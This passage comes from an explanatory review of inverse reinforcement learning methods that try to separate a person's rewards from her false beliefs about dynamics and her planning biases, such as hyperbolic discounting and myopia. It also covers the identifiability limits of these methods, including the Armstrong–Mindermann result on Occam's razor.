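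In the third test, Reddy and colleagues returned to the grid, with the same scramble everywhere, to see whether IRL could recover the reward. They scored each inferred reward by how much of the true reward the best policy for it collected. Standard IRL, which took the user's beliefs to be true, failed to learn the right rewards, but the same algorithm learned accurate ones when given the estimated beliefs. They also tried a method that estimates reward and beliefs together from the same demonstrations, which did better than a random policy but much worse than their own. Their method had the advantage that it could also use demonstrations of tasks with known rewards.

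These tests show that the algorithm can find false beliefs in users who have them and otherwise choose well. Because Reddy and colleagues built the users to match the dynamics explanation, the tests can't show how many human mistakes come from false beliefs about dynamics. The researchers took up that question in a study of 12 people playing a Lunar Lander video game.

### Treating beliefs and reality as separate unknowns

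Researchers were estimating people's internal dynamics before inverse soft Q-learning. Golub, Chase and Yu (2013), in *Learning an Internal Dynamics Model from Control Demonstration*, studied brain-machine interfaces, in which a subject controls a device through recorded brain activity. Sensory feedback arrives late, so the subject has to predict the device's current state from an internal model. Golub and colleagues knew the goal of each task and estimated the internal model, the subject's moment-to-moment predictions and the delay. In an experiment with an animal, they found that the internal model differed from the true dynamics. Reddy and colleagues point out that the method applies only when the dynamics are linear with Gaussian noise and the reward is quadratic.

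Outside the laboratory, an observer often has no tasks with known rewards. Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, set out the problem with three unknowns: the reward, the real dynamics and what the demonstrator believes about the dynamics. Their method, SERD, looks for the values that make the whole record most likely. The record consists of actions and the states that followed them, so its probability is a product of two factors for each step:

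π(a | s) · T_real(s′ | s, a)

The first factor depends on the reward and the internal dynamics, and the second depends only on the real dynamics. So if the observer lets beliefs differ freely from reality, the states that followed the actions contain no information about beliefs. The observer has to infer both the reward and the beliefs from the first factor, which is the same difficulty as with the two buttons.

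In their experiment, Herman and colleagues assumed that the demonstrator knew the true dynamics, so her internal dynamics and the real ones were the same. As tested, Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics (SERD) therefore uses the demonstrator's choices as evidence about the world and doesn't detect false beliefs. For example, if an expert always walks around a forest, the observer has few records of what happens inside it, but can infer from her detours that it is probably hard to walk through.

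Herman and colleagues tested SERD on a navigation task on a satellite image. The simulated agent moved in the intended direction 80% of the time on open ground, but only 30% of the time in forest. The observer had to estimate 45 numbers describing these movements, and how much the agent valued the goal and the lighter parts of the image, such as roads. SERD needed far fewer demonstrations to make good predictions than a standard method that estimated the dynamics first and the reward afterwards. It also estimated the dynamics more accurately, and it made better predictions when they applied its estimates to a second image. They did not try to exploit differences between the expert's beliefs and the true dynamics, but they thought later work could do so and could even produce better policies than the expert's.

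The joint method that did poorly in Reddy and colleagues' grid test was a variant of SERD with unconstrained internal dynamics. Their own algorithm can in principle also run without known rewards, but when they tried this, they found that it usually made the correct beliefs too difficult to learn.

### A prior on how accurate people are

There is a middle course between fixing beliefs to the truth and letting them vary freely. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, estimate reward and beliefs together but penalise beliefs that fit the recorded transitions badly. For each recorded step, their method tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

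log π(a | s) + λ · log T_φ(s′ | s, a)

The first term favours explanations that fit the person's action, and the second favours beliefs under which the state that followed was likely. The weight on the second term, λ, reflects how accurate the observer expects her beliefs to be. If λ is zero, the second term disappears and her beliefs can be anything. If λ is very large, her beliefs have to match the records closely, which amounts to assuming rational expectations wherever there are records.

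Wei and colleagues explain that without such a term, the fitting procedure can make a recorded action look good either by raising the reward for what follows or by changing the beliefs so that the action seems to lead somewhere better. It generally does both, so the observer can't distinguish between "truly high reward and falsely optimistic dynamics". They say their prior relieves this problem only "to some extent".

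Their experiment on a 5×5 grid shows the effect. A simulated expert travelled from one corner to the opposite corner, the only square with a reward. The observer saw 100 demonstrations and had to divide a total weight of 1 among the squares according to how rewarding each seemed.

| How the observer treated beliefs | Weight on the true goal |
|---|---|
| Almost free (λ = 0.001) | 0.21 |
| Expected to be fairly accurate (λ = 0.5) | 0.43 |
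| Expected to be very accurate (λ = 10) | 0.41 |
| Estimated from the transitions first, then fixed | 0.36 |

With λ at 0.001, the observer also concluded that the expert expected to make diagonal moves, which the grid didn't allow. These moves tended to point towards the goal. This is a milder form of the absurd belief that comes from having a single task. Fixing the beliefs beforehand also produced illegal moves, but they pointed in no particular direction, which suggests ordinary estimation error.

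The expert in this experiment had true beliefs, so an observer who expected accuracy was bound to do well. If the expert had believed that diagonal moves were possible, a large λ would have forced the observer to explain her behaviour by the reward instead. The right λ therefore depends on how accurate people's beliefs are in the given setting, which can't be determined from the demonstrations. Wei and colleagues leave the choice of priors for biased demonstrators to future work.

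Their main aim, though, was to train policies that work well from limited data. In situations that the demonstrations don't cover, the second term has no effect, and when λ is large the method produces beliefs under which the learner's own actions turn out badly. Planning with these beliefs keeps the policy close to what the expert did. On a standard set of simulated running and hopping robots, their two algorithms beat earlier methods in six of nine settings. But the pessimism is a by-product of the fitting, so it isn't evidence that the expert was afraid of unfamiliar situations.

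### Beliefs about what the person cannot see

So far the person has known what state she is in and been wrong only about what her actions do. Often she can't see the whole state either. A driver may know how the roads connect but not that an accident has blocked one of them.

In *Inverse Rational Control*, Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018) address such cases, using foraging as their example. They estimate both what the animal or person values and how it assumes the world works. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2019) defines the problem formally. The agent keeps a running estimate of the hidden state, which is a probability for each possible state given everything it has seen and done. It updates this estimate using its own assumptions about how the state changes and how reliable its senses are, then chooses the best action. The observer sees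 the true states and the actions, but not the running estimate, and must find the reward, assumed dynamics and assumed reliability of the senses that best explain the actions.

Suppose a forager keeps returning to a closed box that refills with food at random. If she thinks the box has a 10% chance of refilling each minute, then five minutes after emptying it she puts the chance of finding food at 41%. If the true rate is 20%, the real chance is 67%, so she will probably wait longer than she should. An observer who assumes she knows the true rate may conclude that she finds opening the box a great effort.

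Solving the inverse problem also gives the observer an estimate of what the forager believed at each moment. These beliefs could explain why she opened the box at one time but not at another, even though her general assumptions never changed.

Kwon, Daptardar and colleagues (2020), in a later paper with the same title, extend the approach to continuous states and actions. They first train controllers that behave optimally under a range of possible assumptions. The observer then searches for the assumptions whose optimal behaviour best matches the agent's recorded behaviour. In a test on a simulated agent, the method recovered the agent's internal model. Wei and colleagues object that training requires a distribution of environments with known parameters, which the observer may not have. The method also depends on the agent acting rationally given its assumptions, so any errors in the agent's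 planning will show up as a false assumption or an odd reward.

### False beliefs in ratings and comparisons

People can also reveal what they want by judging a robot's behaviour, and false beliefs can make these judgements misleading too. Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that can't grip hardwood floors, so it sensibly stays out of the living room. Its owner, who doesn't know about the problem, gives it a low rating for leaving the room dirty. A robot that assumes she understands its limits will misread the rating.

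Their method, GeReL, estimates both the person's reward and her beliefs about the robot from such ratings. It assumes that she has in mind a policy that would be best for the robot if it worked as she thinks, and that she rates each demonstration by how well it agrees with this policy:

expected rating = highest rating × [π(a_1 | s_1) · π(a_2 | s_2) · … · π(a_n | s_n)]^(1/n)

The root keeps long demonstrations from scoring badly just because they are long. On a scale up to 5, a three-step demonstration has an expected rating of 4.5 if her policy gives each step a probability of 0.9. If the last probability is 0.1 instead, the expected rating falls to about 2.2. Gong and Zhang then look for the rewards and beliefs that best explain the ratings, starting from a prior over each.

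They tested GeReL on a 7×7 grid with one good corner and one bad corner. The simulated raters had "up" and "down" reversed, or had all four directions mixed up. The figures below give the distance between the inferred and the true reward, so lower is better:

| Method | Up and down reversed | All directions mixed up |
|---|---|---|
| GeReL | 12.2 | 12.6 |
| A variant of SERD adapted to ratings | 16.4 | 17.6 |
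| GeReL with beliefs fixed to the truth | 26.7 | 24.0 |
| Standard maximum-entropy IRL | 23.3 | 28.0 |

When "up" and "down" were reversed, the two methods that assumed the rater's beliefs were true inferred roughly the opposite of what she wanted. Both joint methods got the pattern of rewards right. One of them was a variant of SERD, although Reddy and colleagues had found a variant of SERD much less successful. The two tests used different data. Gong and Zhang's raters judged randomly generated behaviour, including actions they would never have chosen themselves, which may have made the problem easier.

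Gong and Zhang acknowledge that estimating beliefs as well as rewards makes the ambiguity of reward learning worse, and that the known remedies all rely on assumptions built into the method. They don't claim that ratings remove this ambiguity. GeReL also needs the robot's real dynamics, though a robot's designer is more likely to know these than to know what its owner believes.

Later work extends the question to other kinds of feedback. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) proposes a model of how people choose between short pieces of behaviour. It aims to recover the same reward from two people who share it but disagree about the dynamics. In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) pointed out that the influence of false beliefs on feedback in multi-step tasks had largely been assumed, and studied it in a randomised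 experiment. They report that feedback can reflect what people believe about an environment as well as what they want from it.

The methods differ mainly in what the observer has to know or assume in advance:

| Method | What the observer sees | What the observer takes as given | What the observer estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golub, Chase and Yu's method | Control signals | Task goals, linear dynamics | Internal model, predicted states, delay |
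| SERD, as tested | Actions and the states that follow | True beliefs | Reward and real dynamics |
| Inverse soft Q-learning | Actions in several tasks | Rewards of those tasks | Internal dynamics |
| Inverse rational control | Actions and true states | Rational choice given the agent's assumptions | Reward, assumed dynamics, assumed senses |
| GeReL | Ratings of a robot | The robot's real dynamics, how people rate | Reward and beliefs about the robot |
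| Bayesian joint estimation | Actions and the states that follow | How accurate beliefs tend to be | Reward and internal dynamics |

### What the estimates depend on

Inverse soft Q-learning relies on tasks with known rewards, so it can go wrong if the observer is mistaken about those rewards. Suppose an experimenter's payment makes A worth 1.73 more than B, but the person has a private reason to prefer B that is worth 3.46 to her, so she prefers B by 1.73 overall. If she knows the true wiring, she will press L only 20% of the time, and the observer will conclude that she thinks the buttons are swapped. The observer has then mistaken a preference for a false belief, which is the reverse of the earlier mistake.

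Reddy and colleagues also assume that the person's beliefs stay the same throughout the demonstrations, but a beginner at the tiller may correct hers within minutes. If someone who is paid to reach A starts out believing the buttons are swapped and discovers the truth halfway through, she will press L 20% of the time in the first half and 80% in the second. An observer who pools the two halves sees 50% and wrongly infers that she believed the buttons made no difference.

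The observer also has to know the real dynamics or learn them separately. The cost function doesn't include them, but the action-intent prior and internal-to-real transfer both use them. If the observer's model of them is wrong, a machine that corrects the person's actions may replace a good action with a bad one.

The models of belief were also small. Reddy and colleagues state that they used at most seven parameters for continuous tasks, though the point-mass model in their appendix has eight. Describing a person's understanding of a car or a kitchen would take far more, and Reddy and colleagues say that larger models would need better ways to rule out implausible beliefs. Wei and colleagues say the method doesn't extend easily to continuous actions, such as the angle of a steering wheel, although Reddy and colleagues had expected existing sampling techniques to handle these.

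Finally, when the soft-optimal policy can't explain an error as noise, the method attributes it to a wrong belief. Reddy and colleagues suggest that this may be a mistake, because someone who knows the real dynamics perfectly may find it too much work to plan with them and use a simpler model instead. An experienced skipper knows that a boat keeps drifting after she cuts the engine, but in a crowded lock she may steer as if it stopped at once. Her actions would produce the same estimate as those of a beginner who had never thought about drift, but only the beginner would learn anything from an explanation of how boats drift.

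## The case that people plan badly with the right goals and beliefs

Most people can't solve a scrambled Rubik's cube, even though they want each face to be a single colour and can see exactly what every turn does. They fail because it is hard to find a sequence of turns that works, not because they have a different reward or a false belief about the turns. On the planning explanation, many everyday mistakes are similar. The person wants what the observer thinks she wants and knows what her actions lead to, but she fails to work out the best course or to stick to it.

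The soft-optimal policy allows for random planning errors, but many planning errors are systematic. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A soft-optimal model fitted to this person's behaviour could predict their smoking accurately and still be wrong about what they value.

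### Preferences that reverse

People offered $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31 days typically choose the $110. But on day 30, they sometimes prefer $100 immediately to $110 the next day. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) uses this example to introduce time inconsistency.

The reversal can't happen with an ordinary discount factor γ, because each extra day of waiting multiplies a reward's value by γ, however far off that day is, as *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) notes. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward t days away has the weight 1/(1 + kt), where a larger k means more impatience. If k is 1, a day's delay halves the weight of a reward available now, but lowers the weight of a reward 30 days away only from 1/31 to 1/32.

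Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give a small example. A woman can buy a gym membership, which has a reward of −1. At the next step she can exercise, for −16, and at the step after that she enjoys the benefits, worth 30. Going home at any point is worth 0. With k at 1, the plan to buy and exercise is worth this much to her at the start:

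−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

This beats going home. But once she has the membership, exercise is immediate and the benefits are one step away:

−16 + 30/2 = −1

Now she would rather go home. What she does depends on how she handles the reversal. A resolute person sticks to her original plan and exercises. A naive person doesn't foresee the reversal, so she buys the membership and then goes home. A sophisticated person foresees that she would go home, so she doesn't buy the membership.

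An observer who assumes exponential discounting will misread two of the three people. No exponential discount factor makes a person buy the membership and then go home. If γ is above about 0.59 she buys and exercises, and if it is lower she doesn't buy. The observer might therefore conclude that the naive person, who does this, enjoys paying for memberships. The sophisticated person seems not to care much about fitness, though at the start she would give up as much as 1 for a way to force herself to exercise.

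### Looking only a few steps ahead

A myopic planner gives full weight to the next few steps and none to anything later. Suppose the woman at the gym considers only the current step and the next one. At the start, she counts the fee and the exercise, worth −17 together, and goes home. If a friend gives her a membership, she counts the exercise and the benefits, worth 14 together, and exercises. The naive discounter buys a membership and doesn't use it. Both are short-sighted in the everyday sense, but a free membership would help only the myopic planner.

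An observer who wants to correct for a bias therefore needs to know which bias it is. Chan and colleagues found in simulations that treating a myopic person as Boltzmann-rational led to poor inferences about her reward. In many cases, an observer who assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann choice.

### Inferring tastes, beliefs and temptation together

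Evans and his co-authors built a model that allows for hyperbolic discounting and false beliefs at the same time. If the person knows the state of the world, she values an action a that lies d steps in the future as follows:

EU(s, a, d) = R(s, a) / (1 + k·d) + expected value of EU(s′, a′, d + 1)

The naive and sophisticated versions differ only in how a person predicts her next action, a′. A naive person expects to choose it by her present preferences, treating it as still d + 1 steps away. A sophisticated person knows the delay will be zero when she chooses, and predicts her choice accordingly. To allow for false beliefs, the full model also averages over the states she thinks possible.

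The observer uses Bayes' rule to compare many combinations of reward, belief, discount rate, noise and type of planner.

One example is a walk to lunch in a small grid of streets. Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. This is odd whichever she prefers, since an identical doughnut shop was closer to where she started. Under the model, either her choices are very noisy or she is a naive discounter. If she is naive, she must value the cafe more than the doughnuts, or she wouldn't have set out for it, but not by enough to resist the doughnuts when she passed them. Beth reaches the cafe by a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop, as a sophisticated discounter would. But if a noodle shop on her route was closed, she may have been heading there without knowing that.

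Evans and colleagues compared the model's inferences with those of people who saw the same walks. They told 120 participants that the walker knew the area, and showed them earlier trips that suggested the walker liked the cafe. They gave their highest ratings to explanations in which the walker gave in to or avoided temptation. In a second experiment, 71 participants received neither piece of information and wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation. The model also ranked these above temptation, because temptation fits the routes only if the values of the cafe and the doughnuts fall in a narrow range.

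In a third experiment, 50 participants saw someone choose doughnuts twice and the cafe once. The model gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the cafe, and 54% of the participants agreed. The 95% interval for the participants, 47% to 61%, includes an even split, but simply counting the choices would have suggested a preference for doughnuts.

These results show that people readily explain others' behaviour by temptation when they know the others' beliefs are accurate. They are weaker evidence that such explanations are true, because the walkers were invented and nobody could check what they wanted. The researchers themselves call for a better standard than human judgement.

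### Learning how someone plans

Shah and his co-authors tried to learn the person's planning procedure from data instead of assuming a particular bias. They treated a planner as a function that takes a description of the world and a reward and returns a policy. They represented this function with a value iteration network, a neural network whose layers imitate repeated Bellman updates but have trainable parameters.

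If a planner can be any function, it can explain any behaviour under any reward. Shah and colleagues therefore assume that the person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and they add one of two assumptions. The first is that the observer knows the rewards of some tasks. In this case, their algorithm fits the network that models the person's planning to behaviour in those tasks, then freezes it and searches for the rewards that best explain behaviour in the others. The second is that the person is close to optimal, and here no rewards are known. The algorithm for this case trains the network to imitate simulated optimal planners, then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

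They tested both on simulated people in 14×14 grids with seven rewarding or penalising squares. The people were optimal, naive or sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, myopic, overconfident or underconfident, and each type also had a noisy version. The overconfident people thought the most likely result of each move was even likelier than it was, and the underconfident people made the opposite mistake. The score is the reward that an optimal planner would collect by following the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum possible:

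| Simulated person | Assume optimal | Assume Boltzmann | Learn planner, some rewards known | Learn planner, no rewards known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 12 types | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 |
| Naive | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 |
| Myopic | 82.8 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 82.6 |
| Naive, with noise | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 |
| Overconfident, with noise | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 |

Learning the planner did better on average than either standard assumption. The first algorithm's advantage was greatest for noisy hyperbolic discounters. For people who made no random errors, assuming optimality did about as well as learning the planner, probably because these people usually reached the best square eventually and so revealed where it was.

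The network only approximated planning, which lowered its scores. When the simulated person was optimal, an exact planner that assumed near-optimal choice scored 98.1%, against 86.9% for the first learning algorithm. Shah and colleagues conclude that the approximation lowered performance more than learning the bias raised it. Their results support this only for simulated people without random noise. Across all 12 types of simulated person, the exact planner averaged 71.9%, because it did very badly with several of the noisy ones.

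The second algorithm also depended heavily on starting from an optimal planner. Without that step, its score fell from 86.4% to 2.6%, but it was better at predicting what people would do in new grids. For optimal people, it predicted 72.4% of actions correctly, compared with 63.6% for the version that started from an optimal planner. Choosing between the two versions by their predictions would therefore have favoured the one that inferred much worse rewards.

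All of these experiments were simulations, and each used 8,000 demonstrations. Shah and his co-authors also call the assumption that people have the same bias in every task a strong one, since someone may plan well at work but badly at the gym.

### Foresight that varies with the situation

A person may also look further ahead at some moments than at others. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, cite evidence that people plan less deeply under time pressure and tend to stop exploring a line of action once it leads to a large loss. They added this varying foresight to adversarial IRL, which trains a simulated player against a model that learns to distinguish the player's moves from a participant's recorded ones. The model's scores supply the reward that the simulated player learns to earn.

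Their version trains several simulated players that share one reward but sum it over different numbers of steps. Each adds its own estimate of the value of what follows those steps. A separate network, the router, assigns a probability to each planning depth based on the current situation.

 The researchers used records of people playing two games. In the first, 52 participants crossed a series of roads within 30 seconds, for 5,803 attempts in all, and the planning depths ranged from 2 to 10 steps. In the second, 47 participants overtook cars on a three-lane highway, with depths equivalent to 2.4 to 4.8 seconds. The researchers tested each model on maps and traffic scenarios that they had kept out of training. The table gives the share of participants' actions that each model ranked as most likely:

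| Model | Crossing roads | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial IRL | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One fixed planning depth | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Mixture of depths, constant within an attempt | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Mixture of depths that varies with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Direct imitation, with no reward | 68.9% | 79.4% |

The third and fourth rows are the fairest test of the idea, because their models have the same number of parameters and differ only in whether depth can change from moment to moment. Letting it change added 3.0 percentage points in one game and 4.3 in the other. The new model also came closer to how often people waited at the roadside. Its share of steps spent doing nothing was 4.9 points too low, compared with 15.5 for the standard model.

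Direct imitation predicted actions even better than the new model did, so the case for the new model depends on whether its inferred reward and planning depths are meaningful. The evidence for this is mixed. In the highway task, inferred depth changed more when a car was close in participants with higher motor impulsivity scores (a correlation of 0.42 after controlling for task score). But this measure of depth was only weakly reproducible between training runs. In the crossing game, inferred depth varied less in more anxious participants (a correlation of −0.30), but the correlation was no longer statistically significant after controlling for task score.

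Kim and colleagues call the inferred depth a proxy for foresight, and they don't treat the learned reward as the participant's true reward. They show that if each simulated player could estimate later value perfectly, the number of steps it summed would not change, on average, how it rated its actions. The simulated players also learned by practising in the real game, so the model cannot represent a participant who misjudged the cars' speed. Such a misjudgement could show up as a change in inferred depth near cars.

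### What remains unknown when the bias is known

Skalse and Abate prove that an observer generally can't infer a person's reward from her behaviour and then use it to work out what she would do if she were consistently patient. This holds even if the observer knows that she discounts hyperbolically, knows her discount parameter k, and has unlimited records of her behaviour.

One result covers tasks that must end within a limited number of steps and people who choose noisily by resolute, naive or sophisticated values. In nearly all such tasks, for every reward function there is another that would make the person behave in exactly the same way but has a different optimal policy under exponential discounting. The only exception is when the exponential discounter and the person give the same weight to a reward one step away.

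The gym shows how this can happen:

| | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the membership | −1 | 14 |
| Exercise | −16 | −46 |
| Go home after buying | 0 | −30 |
| Enjoy the benefits | 30 | 30 |
| Go home without buying | 0 | 0 |

Under the second reward, the woman enjoys signing up and then dislikes everything about having to decide whether to go. With hyperbolic discounting and k = 1, buying and exercising is worth 1 at the start under either reward, and buying and going home is worth −1. Once she has bought the membership, exercising is worth 1 less than going home under both. A naive or sophisticated person would therefore behave the same way under either reward. But for a patient person with γ = 0.9, buying and exercising is worth 8.9 under the first reward and −3.1 under the second. A machine designed to help her act on her long-term interests would sign her up under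 the first reward and leave her at home under the second.

The observer could rule out the second reward by assuming that going home is worth the same to her with or without a membership. This assumption is reasonable for gyms, but the observer can't infer it from her behaviour.

### Where bad planning and false beliefs merge

A person's policy depends on the transition model she plans with, whether or not she believes it. So an experienced skipper who knows about drift but ignores it when planning steers like a beginner who doesn't know about it, and more data of the same kind won't distinguish them. Reddy and colleagues support the idea that people plan with simplified models by citing Proffitt and Gilden (1989), who found that people have trouble predicting how objects move when several properties matter at once.

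Several standard planning biases also involve a false belief. Shah and his co-authors class overconfidence as a fault in the planner, but they simulate it by changing the transition probabilities, which makes it a false belief about dynamics. In their opening example, a student starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. She is wrong about how much she will get done in two weeks of work. The naive discounter at the gym knows exactly how much effort exercise takes and how it will benefit her, but she has a false belief about what she will do after paying. The sophisticated discounter has no false beliefs, so she is a purer case of the planning explanation.

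Even a short planning horizon can produce the same choices as a false belief about dynamics. A discount factor of 0.9 has the same effect on choices as a belief that the world has a 10% chance of ending at each step. Someone who looks only two steps ahead acts as if she believed the world would end after two steps, though she would deny believing this.

One way to separate the explanations is to ask people what they expect to happen. An experienced skipper will say that the boat drifts after she cuts the engine, while a beginner will say that it stops. But their answers are imperfect evidence of the beliefs they act on. Many cyclists can't explain how they steer, and some people can recite the laws of motion and still misjudge a moving ball.

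An experimenter can also change the circumstances and see whether the behaviour changes. The simplest version of each explanation makes these predictions:

| Why she chooses badly | Told the facts | Given more time to think |
|---|---|---|
| False belief about dynamics | Improves | Stays the same |
| Simplified model, to save effort | Stays the same | Improves |
| Looks too few steps ahead | Stays the same | Improves |
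| Naive discounting | Improves only if the facts include her own future choices | Stays the same |
| Sophisticated discounting | Stays the same | Stays the same |

Someone who merely has a different reward from the one the observer assumed would also stay the same in both columns. But the sophisticated discounter, unlike that person, will give something up to restrict her later choices, as Beth does when she takes the long way round.

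Real interventions don't cleanly separate poor planning from false beliefs. Extra time may remind a person of something she knew about the boat, and a fact about the boat may spare her the planning. The experimenter should therefore tell her how the boat responds without telling her where to steer. Time pressure is easier to control, and Kim et al. propose using it to test whether the planning depth they infer measures foresight. If a skipper allows for drift on an open canal and ignores it only in a crowded lock, she can't simply be ignorant of it.

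Practice is less informative, because it can improve both beliefs and planning. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study an observer watching someone who is still learning a task. They assume either that her average shortfall shrinks towards zero or that her choices approach those of a Boltzmann-rational person. For each kind of learner, they prove that certain methods can recover her preferences to a guaranteed standard, or that no such guarantee is possible. Neither assumption depends on whether she was at first misinformed or a poor planner, so an observer may sometimes be able to learn what she wants without settling that question. These results don't help with the smoker, who may still make the same choice after twenty years.

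## Whether behaviour alone can separate reward from beliefs

Suppose an observer could watch someone for ever and learn exactly how often she takes each action in each state. Identification is the question of whether this record would determine both what she wants and what she believes. According to Rawat and Rust, it generally would not, because there are too many unknowns. With |S| states and |A| actions, a policy has |S|(|A| − 1) free values, while the discount factor, the reward and the beliefs together have 1 + |S|(|A| − 1) + |S|²|A|. For 100 states and four actions, the policy provides 300 values from which to infer 40,301 unknowns.

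The two-button example is a small version of the same problem. The observer knows one number, the log-odds of 1.386, and wants to find three unknowns: the person's believed chance p that L leads to A, her believed chance q that R leads to A, and how much more she values A than B.

### Rewards that fit equally well

Knowing her beliefs and her discount factor would remove most of the unknowns, but not all. A full reward function for 100 states and four actions has 400 entries, so the observer would still be 100 numbers short, one for each state. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out what the missing numbers are. Choose any value v(s) for each state. Exactly one reward then produces the soft-optimal policy that the observer saw and also makes v(s) the value of being in state s:

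r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) · v(s′)

Setting the value function v to zero everywhere gives the reward log π, where π is the person's policy, and this reward fits any behaviour. Since her behaviour doesn't restrict v, the observer can't tell how much of an action's appeal comes from the action itself and how much from where she expects it to lead.

Changing one of these rewards into another is called reward shaping. Rawat and Rust trace it to Ng and colleagues (1999). Take any reward r, choose a number h(s) for each state, and add two terms:

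r_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) · h(s′) − h(s)

It is as if someone lent her money whenever she entered a state and collected it with interest when she left. The loans and repayments cancel, so she has no reason to change what she does.

For example, suppose the person at the buttons knows the true wiring and gets a reward of 1.73 for reaching A. Shaping can replace this with the expected reward for each press, which is 1.56 for L and 0.17 for R, and give nothing for reaching A. She presses L 80% of the time under either reward. But if someone swaps the wires and tells her, she will press L 20% of the time under the first reward and still 80% under the second, because the shaped rewards are based on the old chances of reaching A.

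An observer who only wants to predict what she will do at the same buttons can ignore this ambiguity. Rawat and Rust cite Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021) and van der Laan and colleagues (2026), who show that data can also determine some predictions about new conditions without determining the reward. Suppose an experimenter adds a payment worth 1 for pressing L and leaves the wiring alone. Her log-odds of pressing L rise from 1.386 to 2.386, so she will press it 92% of the time. This holds whether she wants A, wants B and believes the wiring is reversed, or just likes pressing L.

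### The theorem of Armstrong and Mindermann

So far, we have assumed that the observer knows the person is soft-optimal. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. In the paper, a planner maps a person's reward to her policy, and this planner includes her false beliefs as well as her biases. The observer knows the environment and her policy perfectly and has to infer both the planner and the reward.

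For any policy and any reward, some planner maps that reward to that policy, because a planner may ignore the reward and always produce the same policy. So without assumptions about the planner, the policy is no evidence about the reward.

Scientists usually deal with contrived explanations like this by preferring simple ones. The paper's main result is that this preference doesn't help here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the planner and the reward. They then build three absurd explanations that fit any policy:

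| Planner | Reward | Why she does what she does |
|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | 1 for each action she takes, 0 for any other | She always picks the best action |
| Fully anti-rational | −1 for each action she takes, 0 for any other | She always picks the worst action |
| Indifferent | 0 for everything | She would do the same whatever she wanted |

(In the paper, the first planner is "greedy", meaning that it looks only at the immediate reward. For this particular reward, no planner could do better.)

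The three absurd explanations in the table are among the simplest, because each is at most slightly longer than the shortest explanation of any kind. Adding one short instruction, to apply the planner to the reward, to the shortest program for any planner and reward that fit her policy gives the policy itself. A few more instructions turn the policy into any of the three pairs, since each pair needs only the policy and something trivial.

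A similar trick reverses the reward in the correct explanation. Suppose p and R are a person's real planner and reward. A second planner, −p, flips the sign of any reward it receives and then plans as p does. Given −R, it produces the same policy that p produces given R. The observer therefore has a second explanation, of almost the same length, in which the person wants the exact opposite. Ruling out the three absurd pairs does not rule out this one.

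How much this matters depends on how many extra bits of program it takes to flip the signs. Under a prior that halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit, ten extra bits would favour the original by about 1,000 to 1. That number of bits depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that someone could design a language in which the right answer is the shortest program. They assume a "reasonable" language, one that can express operations like flipping a sign briefly, but nobody has a settled definition of "reasonable". More observations of her behaviour wouldn't help, because both explanations predict all of it equally well.

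They also conjecture, with arguments but no proof, that the explanation we would accept is much longer than the absurd ones. An acceptable explanation has to include much detail about human bias. In one experiment, for instance, irrelevant numbers influenced what people would pay for goods, apparently more so for chocolate than for wine. Judgements of rationality also vary between cultures and individuals, so they seem to contain information that the behaviour doesn't.

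Other measures of simplicity don't obviously do better. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that similar results hold if the measure includes the program's running time. Another proposal is to require the planner and the reward to be about equally complex, which would exclude all three pairs in the table. But an observer could meet this requirement by using the indifferent explanation in some states and the rational one in the rest.

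People nevertheless explain each other's behaviour all the time, and their explanations often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that didn't come from observing behaviour, and call these normative assumptions. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, give the example that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. A programmer may build in such assumptions without noticing because they are so familiar, for example when correcting "obvious" errors in data.

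### When only beliefs are free

The theorem allows any planner, including one that aims for low reward. The dynamics explanation allows planners to differ only in the person's beliefs, which removes some of the ambiguity.

In the two-button example, the believed difference p − q must lie between −1 and 1. If the person is soft-optimal and presses L 80% of the time, she must value one place at least 1.386 more than the other. This rules out the indifferent explanation, because a person with no preference would press each button half the time. The reversed explanation is still possible, because she may prefer A or B, depending on where she thinks each button leads.

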